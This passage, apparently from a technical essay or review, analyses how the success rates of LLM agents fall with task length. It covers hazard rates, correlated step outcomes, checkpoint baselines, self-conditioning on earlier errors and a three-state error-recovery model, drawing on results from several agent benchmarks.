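When steps grow as t^0.6, the prefix assumption determines whether the hazard rate falls during a task. The ten-hour task has about 40 steps, which can be arranged in at least two ways. In one, the first hour contains ten steps, just like a one-hour task, and the other 30 are spread over the remaining nine hours. The prefix assumption holds, and the hazard rate per minute falls as the agent works. In the other arrangement, every step takes fifteen minutes, so the hazard rate is constant throughout the task but lower than in a one-hour task.

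Both arrangements give the same success rate at every task length, so no amount of METR's data on final results could distinguish them. But one hour into the ten-hour task, 40% of attempts would have failed under the first arrangement and 19% under the second. Ord's claim that hazard rates decline as a task goes on would be true only of the first.

Claims that the hazard rate rises depend just as much on the prefix assumption. Zhao points out that without it, an apparent rise may mean only that task difficulty grows faster than human time. He proposes an experiment with nested prefixes, in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several points. Researchers could also plant errors in some runs to see whether agents recover from them.

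Such an experiment needs a way to tell, at each cut-off, whether an attempt can still succeed. This is straightforward if the task is to process a long list one entry at a time. It is much harder for debugging, where an agent that has spent an hour ruling out possible causes may be making good progress but have no results to score.

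## Subtasks whose outcomes are linked

An agent's steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has misunderstood a codebase will probably get several steps wrong, and one that has found the right documentation will get several right. But an exponential curve doesn't require independence. When some runs are better than others throughout, agents finish long tasks more often than the product rule predicts.

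The chance of completing a chain is always the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the chance of completing a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. If these chances are all equal, the survival curve is exponential, even if the steps are linked. Liu and colleagues derive exponential decay by assuming that errors are independent, which is sufficient but stronger than necessary.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time until its first mistake, and only 50% of the time after that. Its steps are strongly linked, but if a single mistake ruins the task, the agent still completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, the same as it would with independent steps at 99%. The 50% rate doesn't affect the completion rate because it applies only after the task has already failed.

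This agent's average accuracy per step across all runs, including the ruined ones, falls to 68% by step 100. Multiplying the 100 averages gives less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing, but the true chance is 37%.

Real agents seem to make mistakes in clusters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent makes a tool call that departs from the standard path, its next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too, for the same model and task. It also reports that a coding agent running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that second gap may exist because hard tasks produce more failed edits. Neither figure is evidence against an exponential curve if the first error makes the whole task fail, but both matter more if the agent can recover, as the coding agent often did.

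A researcher can measure conditional step accuracy directly by starting the agent at a chosen step with all earlier steps done correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. A known strategy gives the correct position before every move, so the researchers could test models on a random sample of moves. The error rate per move stayed very stable as they added disks. This method gives the conditional step accuracy of a full run only if a successful run carries nothing but the position from one move to the next.

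### A cause shared by a whole run

The outcomes of subtasks within a run are usually linked. For example, an agent may choose a good or poor plan in its first few minutes and then work with it for hours. Suppose that each run has its own step accuracy, Q, which stays the same throughout, and that the steps within a run are otherwise independent. The chance of completing n steps is then the average of Q^n over all runs, written E[Q^n]. Applying the product rule to the average step accuracy would instead give (E[Q])^n.

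The prediction can never be too high. Call the average accuracy μ. For n of 2 or more, the graph of x^n bends upwards between 0 and 1, so it never goes below its tangent line at μ:

x^n ≥ μ^n + nμ^(n-1)(x - μ)

Now put Q in place of x and average over all runs. The average of Q - μ is zero, so the last term disappears, leaving

E[Q^n] ≥ (E[Q])^n

The two sides are equal only if every run has the same accuracy.

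For example, suppose half the runs never make a mistake and the other half get 98% of steps right. The average step accuracy is 99%.

| Steps | Actual success rate | Product rule at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 50 | 68% | 61% |
| 100 | 57% | 37% |
| 200 | 51% | 13% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% |

Over ten steps, the error in the product rule's estimate would be hard to detect. Over 100 steps, the estimate is 20 percentage points too low, and by 500 steps the rule predicts almost certain failure for an agent that succeeds half the time. The rule gives this agent a 50% horizon of 69 steps, but the agent's actual success rate never falls below 50%.

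The hazard rate falls during these runs, although no run gets any safer. At the first step, conditional step accuracy is 99%. By step 100 it is 99.8%, because 88% of the runs that are still going are ones that never make mistakes. An observer who saw only the falling hazard rate might conclude that the agent was learning as it worked. (The same calculation applies when the tasks differ instead of the runs.)

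Even if some steps in a run are harder than others, the product of the average accuracies is still no higher than the true chance of completing the run, as long as whatever makes a run better at one step doesn't make it worse at another.

### The claim that correlation speeds up failure

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. In an appendix, they suppose that each of T steps fails with probability ε, and that the failures of any two steps have a positive covariance, ρε². The variance of the number of failed steps is then

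Tε(1-ε) + T(T-1)ρε²

The second term grows with the square of T. They conclude that the chance of no failures is at most

exp(-εT - ρε²T(T-1)/2)

which is lower than the figure for independent steps and falls faster than an exponential.

The example above satisfies their assumptions. The failure rate is 0 in half the runs and 0.02 in the others, so it averages 0.01, and the covariance between any two steps is 0.0001, which makes ρ equal to 1. Their formula limits the success rate over 100 steps to at most 22%, but the actual rate is 57%. The formula fails even over two steps, though only in the fourth decimal place.

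The variance formula is correct. In the example, the variance of the number of failures doubles from 0.99 to 1.98. But the average is still one failure per run, so the larger variance means that the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Half the runs have none, and the rest have two on average. With independent steps, the failures would be spread more evenly and only 37% of runs would have none. When one failure is enough to ruin a task, this concentration raises the success rate, because the second and third failures happen in runs that have already failed.

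The appendix gives the covariance the wrong sign, which is easiest to see with two steps. The chance that neither fails is 1 minus each step's chance of failing, plus the chance that both fail, which the subtraction counted twice. Positive covariance makes a double failure more likely, so it raises the chance that neither step fails.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that the chance of failure grows at least as fast as ε exp(ρT). This cannot hold for large T, because the probability would exceed 1.

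Their experiments give the claim little more support. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted into four groups by how long the tasks take humans. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. They give two examples to show that success fell faster than the product rule allows. One is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. They predict a 33% success rate for the 30-minute to two-hour group by treating a long task as four short ones, but the model's actual rate was 22%.

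But applying the same calculation to the reported success rates of all ten models puts eight of them above the prediction. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, succeeded on 63% of those tasks, compared with a predicted 30%. Each group contains different tasks, so none of these comparisons, in either direction, provides much evidence about how steps within a run are linked.

### When linked outcomes lower success

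Linked outcomes do lower the chance of success when the runs that do well at one step tend to do badly at another. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate both directions with a coin toss. If two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, each has an accuracy of 50% and the task succeeds 50% of the time, where the product rule gives 25%. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still has an accuracy of 50%, but the task never succeeds. In general, for two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance of getting both right is

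p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1-p₁) p₂(1-p₂))

Limited time could make the outcomes of subtasks negatively correlated. Suppose an agent has time to do only one of two hard steps carefully, and picks that step at random. It gets a step right 90% of the time when it works carefully and 50% of the time when it hurries. Each step then has an average accuracy of 70%, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 49%. But every run has one careful step and one hurried step, so the true rate is 90% × 50%, or 45%. A shortcut that passes an early test but makes later work harder has a similar effect.

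In the second coin example, the first step can reach its own goal and still leave the task impossible. Lin and colleagues point out that we can instead define a correct step as one after which the task can still succeed. This definition matches the meaning of failure in a survival curve. Under it, the first step always fails, so the product of conditional step accuracies is correctly zero. However, someone watching the run can't easily tell whether the task can still succeed.

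Success rates also fall below the product rule's prediction when agents are less accurate on a step late in a run than on the same step in isolation. This drop in conditional step accuracy can happen without any correlation between steps.

### The same subtasks alone and in chains

A direct way to test the product rule is to run the same subtasks separately and then in a chain. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this with 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work for Postman, which makes software for developing APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Their benchmark has 13 simulated environments, or "worlds", each with its own API and a storyline of up to 20 segments. A typical segment begins with a failed request. In one, a nightly data download has stopped because a login token has expired, and the agent has to refresh the token and report the current reading.

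Each segment is available both as a separate task and as part of longer chains in the same world, with the same tools. Every model attempted every task five times. Averaged across models, agents passed 93% of the separate tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments. If its failures were independent across segments, it would complete about 35% of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%.

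That 72.7% includes two worlds whose 20-segment chains no model ever completed. In both, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention, although a reference solution passed. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions were at fault or the chains were too hard. GPT-5.5 completed 88.9% of the chains in the other nine full-length worlds. Across all 19 models, the product rule predicted a success rate of 41.4% in those nine worlds, but the observed rate was 74.4%. For chains of two segments, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, though large errors in individual worlds cancel out in those totals.

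Wan and colleagues calculated the predictions for each model and world separately, so the gap doesn't come from mixing strong models with weak ones or easy worlds with hard ones. One of the two explanations they suggest is that a model that handles a world's early segments also tends to handle its later ones, which would be a shared cause of the kind described above.

The other is that the chains were easier than they look. The grader checked only the last segment's answer and final state and the earlier results that later work depended on, and the designers deliberately kept such dependencies sparse. Half of the successful 20-segment runs in the nine worlds used 14 tool calls or fewer, so these agents can't have worked through all 20 segments one at a time.

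This second explanation could account for the whole gap. If only about seven of the 20 segments had to succeed, the product rule would predict roughly 73% with no correlation between segments. The experiment shows that multiplying the separate pass rates predicts success on these chains poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from linked outcomes and how much from segments that agents could safely skip. Grading every segment in every chain would help separate the two.

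The failures weren't spread evenly across the worlds either. Of the 219 failed 20-segment runs in the nine worlds, 169 reached the correct final state and failed only because the agent reported the answer wrongly, and 167 of those came from two worlds. In the other seven worlds, about 92% of runs succeeded. So most failures seem to come from particular requirements that nearly every model failed to meet, rather than from chance differences between runs.

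The estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few worlds. GPT-5.5's 72.7% is based on eleven worlds and has a 90% confidence interval of 45.5% to 90.9%, which still excludes the product rule's 35%.

### The product rule as a baseline

Wan and colleagues used the product rule as a baseline. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers need such a baseline to claim they have found a failure specific to long tasks, but not to measure how often an agent completes the whole task. Their example is a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The product rule predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time, so a success rate near 41% would be no evidence that the agent has special difficulty with long tasks, while a rate of 10% would need further explanation.

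The baseline works as follows. The researchers divide a task into stages in advance, each with its own test for completion. They start the agent at each stage from a saved checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already complete, and measure how often it passes. They multiply these rates to get an expected success rate, then run the whole task from the beginning with the same agent and compare. Peng and colleagues call the result the horizon residual:

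Γ = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

For the four repairs, an observed success rate of 10% gives a residual of ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A positive residual means the agent did worse on the full task than the baseline predicts, and a negative one means it did better. The same formula gives -0.59 for the nine APIFlow-Bench worlds, although those chains don't meet the conditions for the baseline because of the selective grading.

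Checkpoints have a drawback when the steps in a run share a cause. Each test from a checkpoint begins a new run, which may be good or poor. In the earlier example, half the runs were perfect and half were 98% accurate, so tests from checkpoints would give 99% accuracy at every step and an expected success rate of 37% over 100 steps. Full runs keep the same quality throughout, so 57% of them succeed. The residual would be -0.44 even though the agent could not recover from errors and did not benefit from seeing its earlier work. A shared cause can also hide a decline in accuracy, since the two push the residual in opposite directions and may leave it near zero.

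A checkpoint may also reveal how to divide up the problem, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. An agent's own solution to one stage may be valid but incompatible with the next checkpoint. Agents that start each stage separately may get more time in total. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable choices of checkpoint could give residuals with opposite signs, and recommend drawing a conclusion only when every choice declared in advance gives the same sign.

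Measuring a residual also takes many runs. If the researchers tested each of the four repairs 100 times and the whole task 100 times, a residual of 1.41 would have a standard error of about 0.32, so the agent's shortfall could be anywhere from about twofold to nearly eightfold. Most of that uncertainty arises because the agent completed the whole task only ten times.

A drop in accuracy during a chain doesn't necessarily mean that the product rule has failed. Peng and colleagues describe results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes, which were often wrong. The second figure averages runs with and without earlier errors, while the chance of fixing every bug in a chain depends only on the runs with no errors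 so far. The agents might therefore still complete whole chains as often as the product rule predicts, but the published comparison doesn't include that calculation.

### Limits on the error of the product rule

When researchers have measured each step's accuracy across complete runs, they can put a limit on how far wrong the product rule is. Let pₖ be the accuracy of step k averaged over all runs, including those that have already made a mistake, and qₖ its conditional step accuracy as before. The true success rate is the product of the qₖ, and the product rule uses the pₖ. Replacing one qₖ with pₖ changes the product by at most the difference between them, because the other factors are all between 0 and 1. Making the replacements one at a time gives the bound that Lin and colleagues publish as their Proposition 2:

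|true success rate - product of the pₖ| ≤ |q₂ - p₂| + |q₃ - p₃| + … + |qₙ - pₙ|

For the half-perfect runs over 100 steps, the right-hand side is 43 percentage points. The actual error is 20.

Each difference depends on ρₖ, the correlation between getting step k right and having made no earlier mistakes:

qₖ - pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1-pₖ)) √((1-Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance of getting all the steps before k right. For a step with an average accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 3 percentage points if half the runs are still free of mistakes and 6 points if only a fifth are. A weak correlation between steps can therefore produce large errors in long tasks. It also makes the bound less useful, and in one 20-step setting that Lin and colleagues consider typical, correlations of about 0.13 make it uninformative by pushing it above 1.

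Few researchers have measured these correlations in agents. Lin and colleagues measured them in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which an agent acts and sees the result. The correlation was positive for both models they tested, and the product rule underestimated the chance of a run without mistakes at every length beyond a few steps. They also tested chains of separate questions under four conditions. The correlation was positive only when the reasoning for successive questions shared a context, and even then it was barely distinguishable from zero.

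A positive correlation can come from the way a task is built rather than from the agent's behavior, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows. Suppose a security agent identifies the exact type of an attack and also its broader family, and always gets the type wrong when it gets the family wrong. If it gets the family wrong 10% of the time and the type wrong 20% of the time, the two errors have a correlation of 0.67 because the family contains the type. Some inputs are also hard for every model at every stage, so two different models working on separate stages would tend to fail on the same inputs.

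## Step accuracy that changes during a run

Even if an agent's steps succeed or fail independently, the agent may be more or less likely to make a mistake at step 200 than at step 2. Either way, the survival curve is not exponential.

If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second half is riskier than the first, so the success rate on a task twice as long is lower than the squaring rule predicts. The success rate is higher than predicted if the hazard rate falls. The table compares three invented agents, each with a 50% chance of getting through the first hour. Their survival follows Weibull curves with different within-task shape parameters, k.

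| Time into the task | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 84% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

The differences are largest far from the midpoint. The agent with the falling hazard rate is 99% reliable for three seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the agent with the constant rate and three and a half minutes for the agent with the rising rate.

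If the hazard rate rises during a long run, handing the remaining work to a fresh agent may help. But if it falls because the agent is learning, a fresh agent would repeat the risky early period.

### Why the hazard rate might rise or fall

One reason to expect a rising hazard rate is that the model's context, the text it has to take into account at each step, grows as it works, so an instruction from the first minute becomes a small part of a long record. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but when no error message prompted them, they tended to overlook details they had read early on. They also left out small final steps after long stretches of gathering and building.

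Agents also change the things they work on. A coding agent's tenth fix has to work with its first nine, including any parts it did badly.

Conversely, the hazard rate falls if the start of a task is the riskiest part, as in the earlier example. It may also fall as an agent learns about its environment, such as which commands work and where the relevant files are. Even without learning, the hazard rate across many runs can fall because the weaker runs fail first.

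These causes can operate together. An agent might have a high hazard rate at first, a lower one once it understands the task, and a higher one again when its context becomes long. The resulting survival curve could look nearly exponential over a limited range of task lengths.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant on a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result.

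They ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

An agent with a constant accuracy of 97% would last 23 turns before reaching that point. Qwen3-32B's early collapse therefore suggests that later turns were harder for it than the first. This may be partly because the sum starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition. When Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs. The models slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total, even if they received the numbers directly. Keeping track of the total seems to have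 been the main difficulty.

The researchers also kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words they gave the models at once. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with groups of intermediate size. Ord's second formulation requires the chance of success to be the same however one divides the work, so it does not hold even on this task.

### Rewriting the history

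Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could therefore have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it.

To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history had no errors, past mistakes couldn't be the reason. Since they always measured at the same turn, any further drop as they added errors had to come from the errors.

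Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, and that it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call the second effect self-conditioning. They propose that it occurs because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

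Larger models lost less accuracy over long runs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell when the history did contain errors, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning.

Thinking did remove it in the Qwen3 models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

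Not every kind of reasoning is enough, however. Gemma3 models still became less accurate as the researchers added errors, even when they followed a prompt to reason step by step. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns helped, but it shortened the context as well as removing old mistakes.

The Qwen3 result may not extend to other tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, like ordinary ones, were less likely to get an item right after getting more of the earlier items wrong. The pattern held in most of its tasks, though models were more robust when writing code. The comparison uses the models' own mistakes and does not alter the history, so hard problems that produce errors throughout may explain some of the pattern. Thinking can even make rote work worse, as in *SepSeq* (2026), where the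 thinking version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much less accurate than the ordinary version at repeating medium-length lists of numbers.

Thinking greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues then looked for the longest list that each thinking model could add with at least 80% accuracy. It was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant and it never corrected itself, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 numbers. But a model can add parts of a list separately, so GPT-5 may not have added its 2,176 numbers in a chain of 2,176 successive steps.

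Sinha and colleagues also searched failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks for behavior similar to self-conditioning, in which agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. Using another team's annotations, they estimated that this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, and 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop. These estimates depend on subjective judgments, and without successful runs for comparison they can't show how often repeated mistakes caused the failure.

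### Accuracy after a clean history

If the first error ends a task, self-conditioning cannot bend the survival curve, because it affects only runs that have already failed.

This applies to Sinha and colleagues' measure of task accuracy, which counts only runs without mistakes. Self-conditioning helps explain why average turn accuracy kept falling, but it can't explain why most of Qwen3-32B's runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. Task accuracy could fall faster than an exponential only if turn accuracy changed even when all earlier answers were correct. The clean-history experiment found such a change for the smaller models.

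The test is also unusually direct because the researchers' clean history was the same text that a perfect run would have produced. Each turn had only one correct total, and these models wrote only a total.

The largest models' "nearly perfect" accuracy is compatible with a large rise in the hazard rate. If the error rate grew from 0.1% to 0.5% per turn, accuracy would still look nearly perfect, but the hazard rate would rise fivefold. To save money, Sinha and colleagues ran the frontier models only 20 to 50 times. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, which gives a half-life of about 11 turns. The result therefore rules out a large drop in accuracy over 100 turns but doesn't establish a constant hazard rate.

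Past errors matter when a run can continue after an error and still succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Difficult stretches of a task probably account for some of the gap, since they can produce several errors in a row.

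Suppose an agent with the software engineering figures attempts a 20-step task, and its first step has a 3% error rate. If every error is fatal, it succeeds 54% of the time, and the 40.4% error rate after a wrong step has no effect. If the task tolerates one wrong step, the agent succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 88% if a wrong step didn't make the next one riskier.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes several findings of this kind as consistent with hazard rates that rise after errors. That description applies only to errors that an agent can survive, because a fatal error ends the run.

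### Fixing a series of bugs

Coding agents often keep working after an unnoticed mistake, and their later changes then have to build on it. To measure this effect, Jin, Tung and colleagues assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects (*ChainSWE*, 2026). Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, and the bugs in each chain affect overlapping code. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing context.

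Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they built on correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own changes. The rate fell with every combination of model and context management.

When GPT-5.5 built on its own changes, it fixed 63% of first bugs, 41% of second bugs and 28% of third bugs. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves, since it fixed 61%, 70% and 76% when it started from correct code.

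Whole-chain success changed much less. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own work. This measure fits p^n because one missed bug makes the whole chain fail, although Jin and colleagues consider it less informative for that reason. The bugs fixed from correct code provide the kind of baseline that Peng and colleagues recommend. The horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16, so agents completed whole chains only slightly less often than expected from their results on separate bugs.

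Most of the loss in accuracy per bug must therefore come from chains that had already gone wrong. This is especially clear for GPT-5.5, whose success rates at each position and on whole chains imply that it fixed the third bug in at least half of the runs in which it had fixed the first two, and in at most 13% of the others. When it started from correct code, it fixed the third bug in at least 59% of those other chains, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures.

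The remaining gap in whole-chain success could reflect a modest rise in the hazard rate. A fix can pass its own tests and still cause a later test to fail. In one chain, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in the setup that kept the agent's full transcript. In 318 of these cases, the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to the agent's earlier changes, though some were probably chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on another. Where they could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

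The state of the code mattered more than the length of the conversation. Letting agents keep their transcript from one bug to the next left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%, perhaps because it could use information about the code from earlier bugs. Shortening the context didn't prevent the decline. Accuracy per bug fell by 33% when agents kept the full transcript within each session, by 40% when a model summarised older messages, and by 41% when the agent delegated viewing and editing files to other agents.

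These models are newer than the ones Sinha and colleagues tested, and they remain sensitive to their own past mistakes. But the obstacle is different, because a model may be able to ignore a wrong number in a transcript, but it can't fix the next bug in a broken repository without dealing with the code as it stands.

### Longer tasks with higher error rates

On some simple tasks, success does fall faster than exponentially. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a cyclic alphabet, add long whole numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

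They fitted the success rate on a task of N letters, digits or symbols with the formula

S(N) = exp(-β₀ N α^(N-1))

If α is 1, the curve is exponential with a constant error rate β₀, and if α is above 1, the error rate per step grows with N. The exponential fitted clearly worse on all 19 combinations of model and task. The fitted values of α were only 1.003 to 1.10, but even a small excess over 1 has a large effect when N is in the tens or hundreds. The length at which success fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344.

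The data did not establish this particular formula. A Weibull curve fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations, and the differences in fit among the more flexible curves were small compared with their advantage over the exponential.

In these experiments, N is the length of the whole task, so the results don't show that the hazard rate rises within a run. A model may be less accurate on a 100-letter string from the first letter because it has more text to keep track of. Its hazard rate could then be constant within every string but higher for longer strings. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but a constant rate that depends on string length would produce the same curves. Ruling this out requires the prefix assumption, which may well fail here.

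*LongProc* (2025) found a similar pattern in longer written procedures. It predicted each model's accuracy on longer outputs from the model's results at about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, assuming a constant error rate per entry. Actual error rates were generally higher than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the predictions on two tasks.

One possible reason is that a longer text contains more places that look alike. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports an experiment with strings of fixed length, each made from a short pattern repeated with small random changes. Models copied the strings less accurately as the number of repeats increased. They may have lost their place among similar passages, which would raise the error rate even if they had made no earlier mistake.

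Splitting a long task can help when the error rate per step is higher in longer tasks. Hou and colleagues divided the Pauli strings into pieces and had the model multiply each piece separately, then combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which success fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. With a constant error rate per symbol, splitting would have made no difference. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the pieces. Even when all its pieces were correct, its final answer was right only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

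The improvement for Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent both with errors becoming more likely towards the end of a string and with errors being more likely throughout a longer one, because shorter pieces would help in either case. Recording the position of the first wrong symbol in each answer would help to distinguish the two cases.

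## Errors that can be noticed and repaired

An agent that writes a bug often finds out minutes later, when a test fails, and fixes it. When errors can be repaired, the chance of success also depends on how quickly the agent repairs them and how quickly an unrepaired error becomes impossible to undo.

A long time can pass in a run between a mistake and its consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. For most of that time it could still have looked up the right person and asked again.

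### A model with three states

The same paper describes this situation with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. The table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in one step.

| Current state | Next: clean | Next: contaminated | Next: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 - q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 - r - b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

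Here q is the error rate, r is the recovery rate, and b is the rate at which contaminated runs fail for good. A clean run must become contaminated before it can fail. The paper's example uses the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. If r is 0.2, the agent eventually repairs 80% of its errors, since repair is four times as likely as failure at each contaminated step.

Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard rate is b multiplied by the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. The hazard rate is zero at the first step because every run starts clean. With r = 0.2, it rises to 0.15% at the second step, 0.39% at the fifth and 0.52% at the tenth, then levels off at about 0.55%. By then, new errors contaminate clean runs about as fast as repairs and failures remove contaminated ones, so the contaminated share stays at 11%.

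To find this long-run hazard rate for any q, r and b, call it x. The contaminated share of surviving runs is then x/b, and the clean share is 1 - x/b. When the shares are steady, the number of clean runs shrinks by the same factor, 1 - x, as the number of surviving runs:

(1 - x)(1 - x/b) = (1 - q)(1 - x/b) + r(x/b)

The right-hand side adds the clean runs that stay clean to the contaminated runs that recover. Multiplying by b and rearranging gives

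x² - (q + r + b)x + qb = 0

The smaller solution, x, is the long-run hazard rate, and 1 - x is the larger eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix that remains after removing the failed state. This eigenvalue is 0.97 when r = 0 and 0.9945 when r = 0.2, which gives long-run half-lives of 23 and 127 steps.

| Recovery rate r | Long-run half-life | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
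| 0 | 23 steps | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 54 steps | 31% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 79 steps | 44% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 127 steps | 59% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 150 steps | 64% | 58% |

The long-run half-life applies only once the hazard rate has levelled off. Without recovery, the hazard rate takes more than 100 steps to level off, and half the runs are still going at step 43, even though the long-run half-life is 23 steps.

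Long-run survival in this model depends just as much on the error rate and the failure rate as on the recovery rate, although the paper concludes that it depends mainly on the recovery rate. At a recovery rate of r = 0.2, the half-life is 127 steps. Doubling the recovery rate extends it to 220 steps, halving the error rate to 242, and halving the failure rate to 233.

### Recovery and the shape of the curve

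The good fit of a constant hazard rate doesn't imply that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", although Ord took it as a sign of this in 2025. In the three-state model with r = 0.2, the agent makes an error on 3% of its clean steps and repairs four out of five errors, yet its survival curve is almost exponential. That curve stays within two percentage points of the curve for an agent that makes a fatal error on 0.55% of steps and never repairs anything, so nobody could realistically tell the two agents apart by their success rates.

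A half-life measures how often errors go unrepaired. An agent that makes few errors can have the same half-life as one that makes many and fixes most of them, so researchers have to examine the individual runs to tell the two apart.

Ord suggested that people's success rates might fall more slowly than an exponential because people are better at correcting failed subtasks. In this model, where recovery happens at a steady rate, better correction would lengthen the half-life, but the chance of surviving would still fall exponentially on long tasks.

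A run that survives to the end still gives a wrong answer if it is contaminated at that point, even though the agent might have fixed the problem with more time. With r = 0.2, 59% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and 53% are clean.

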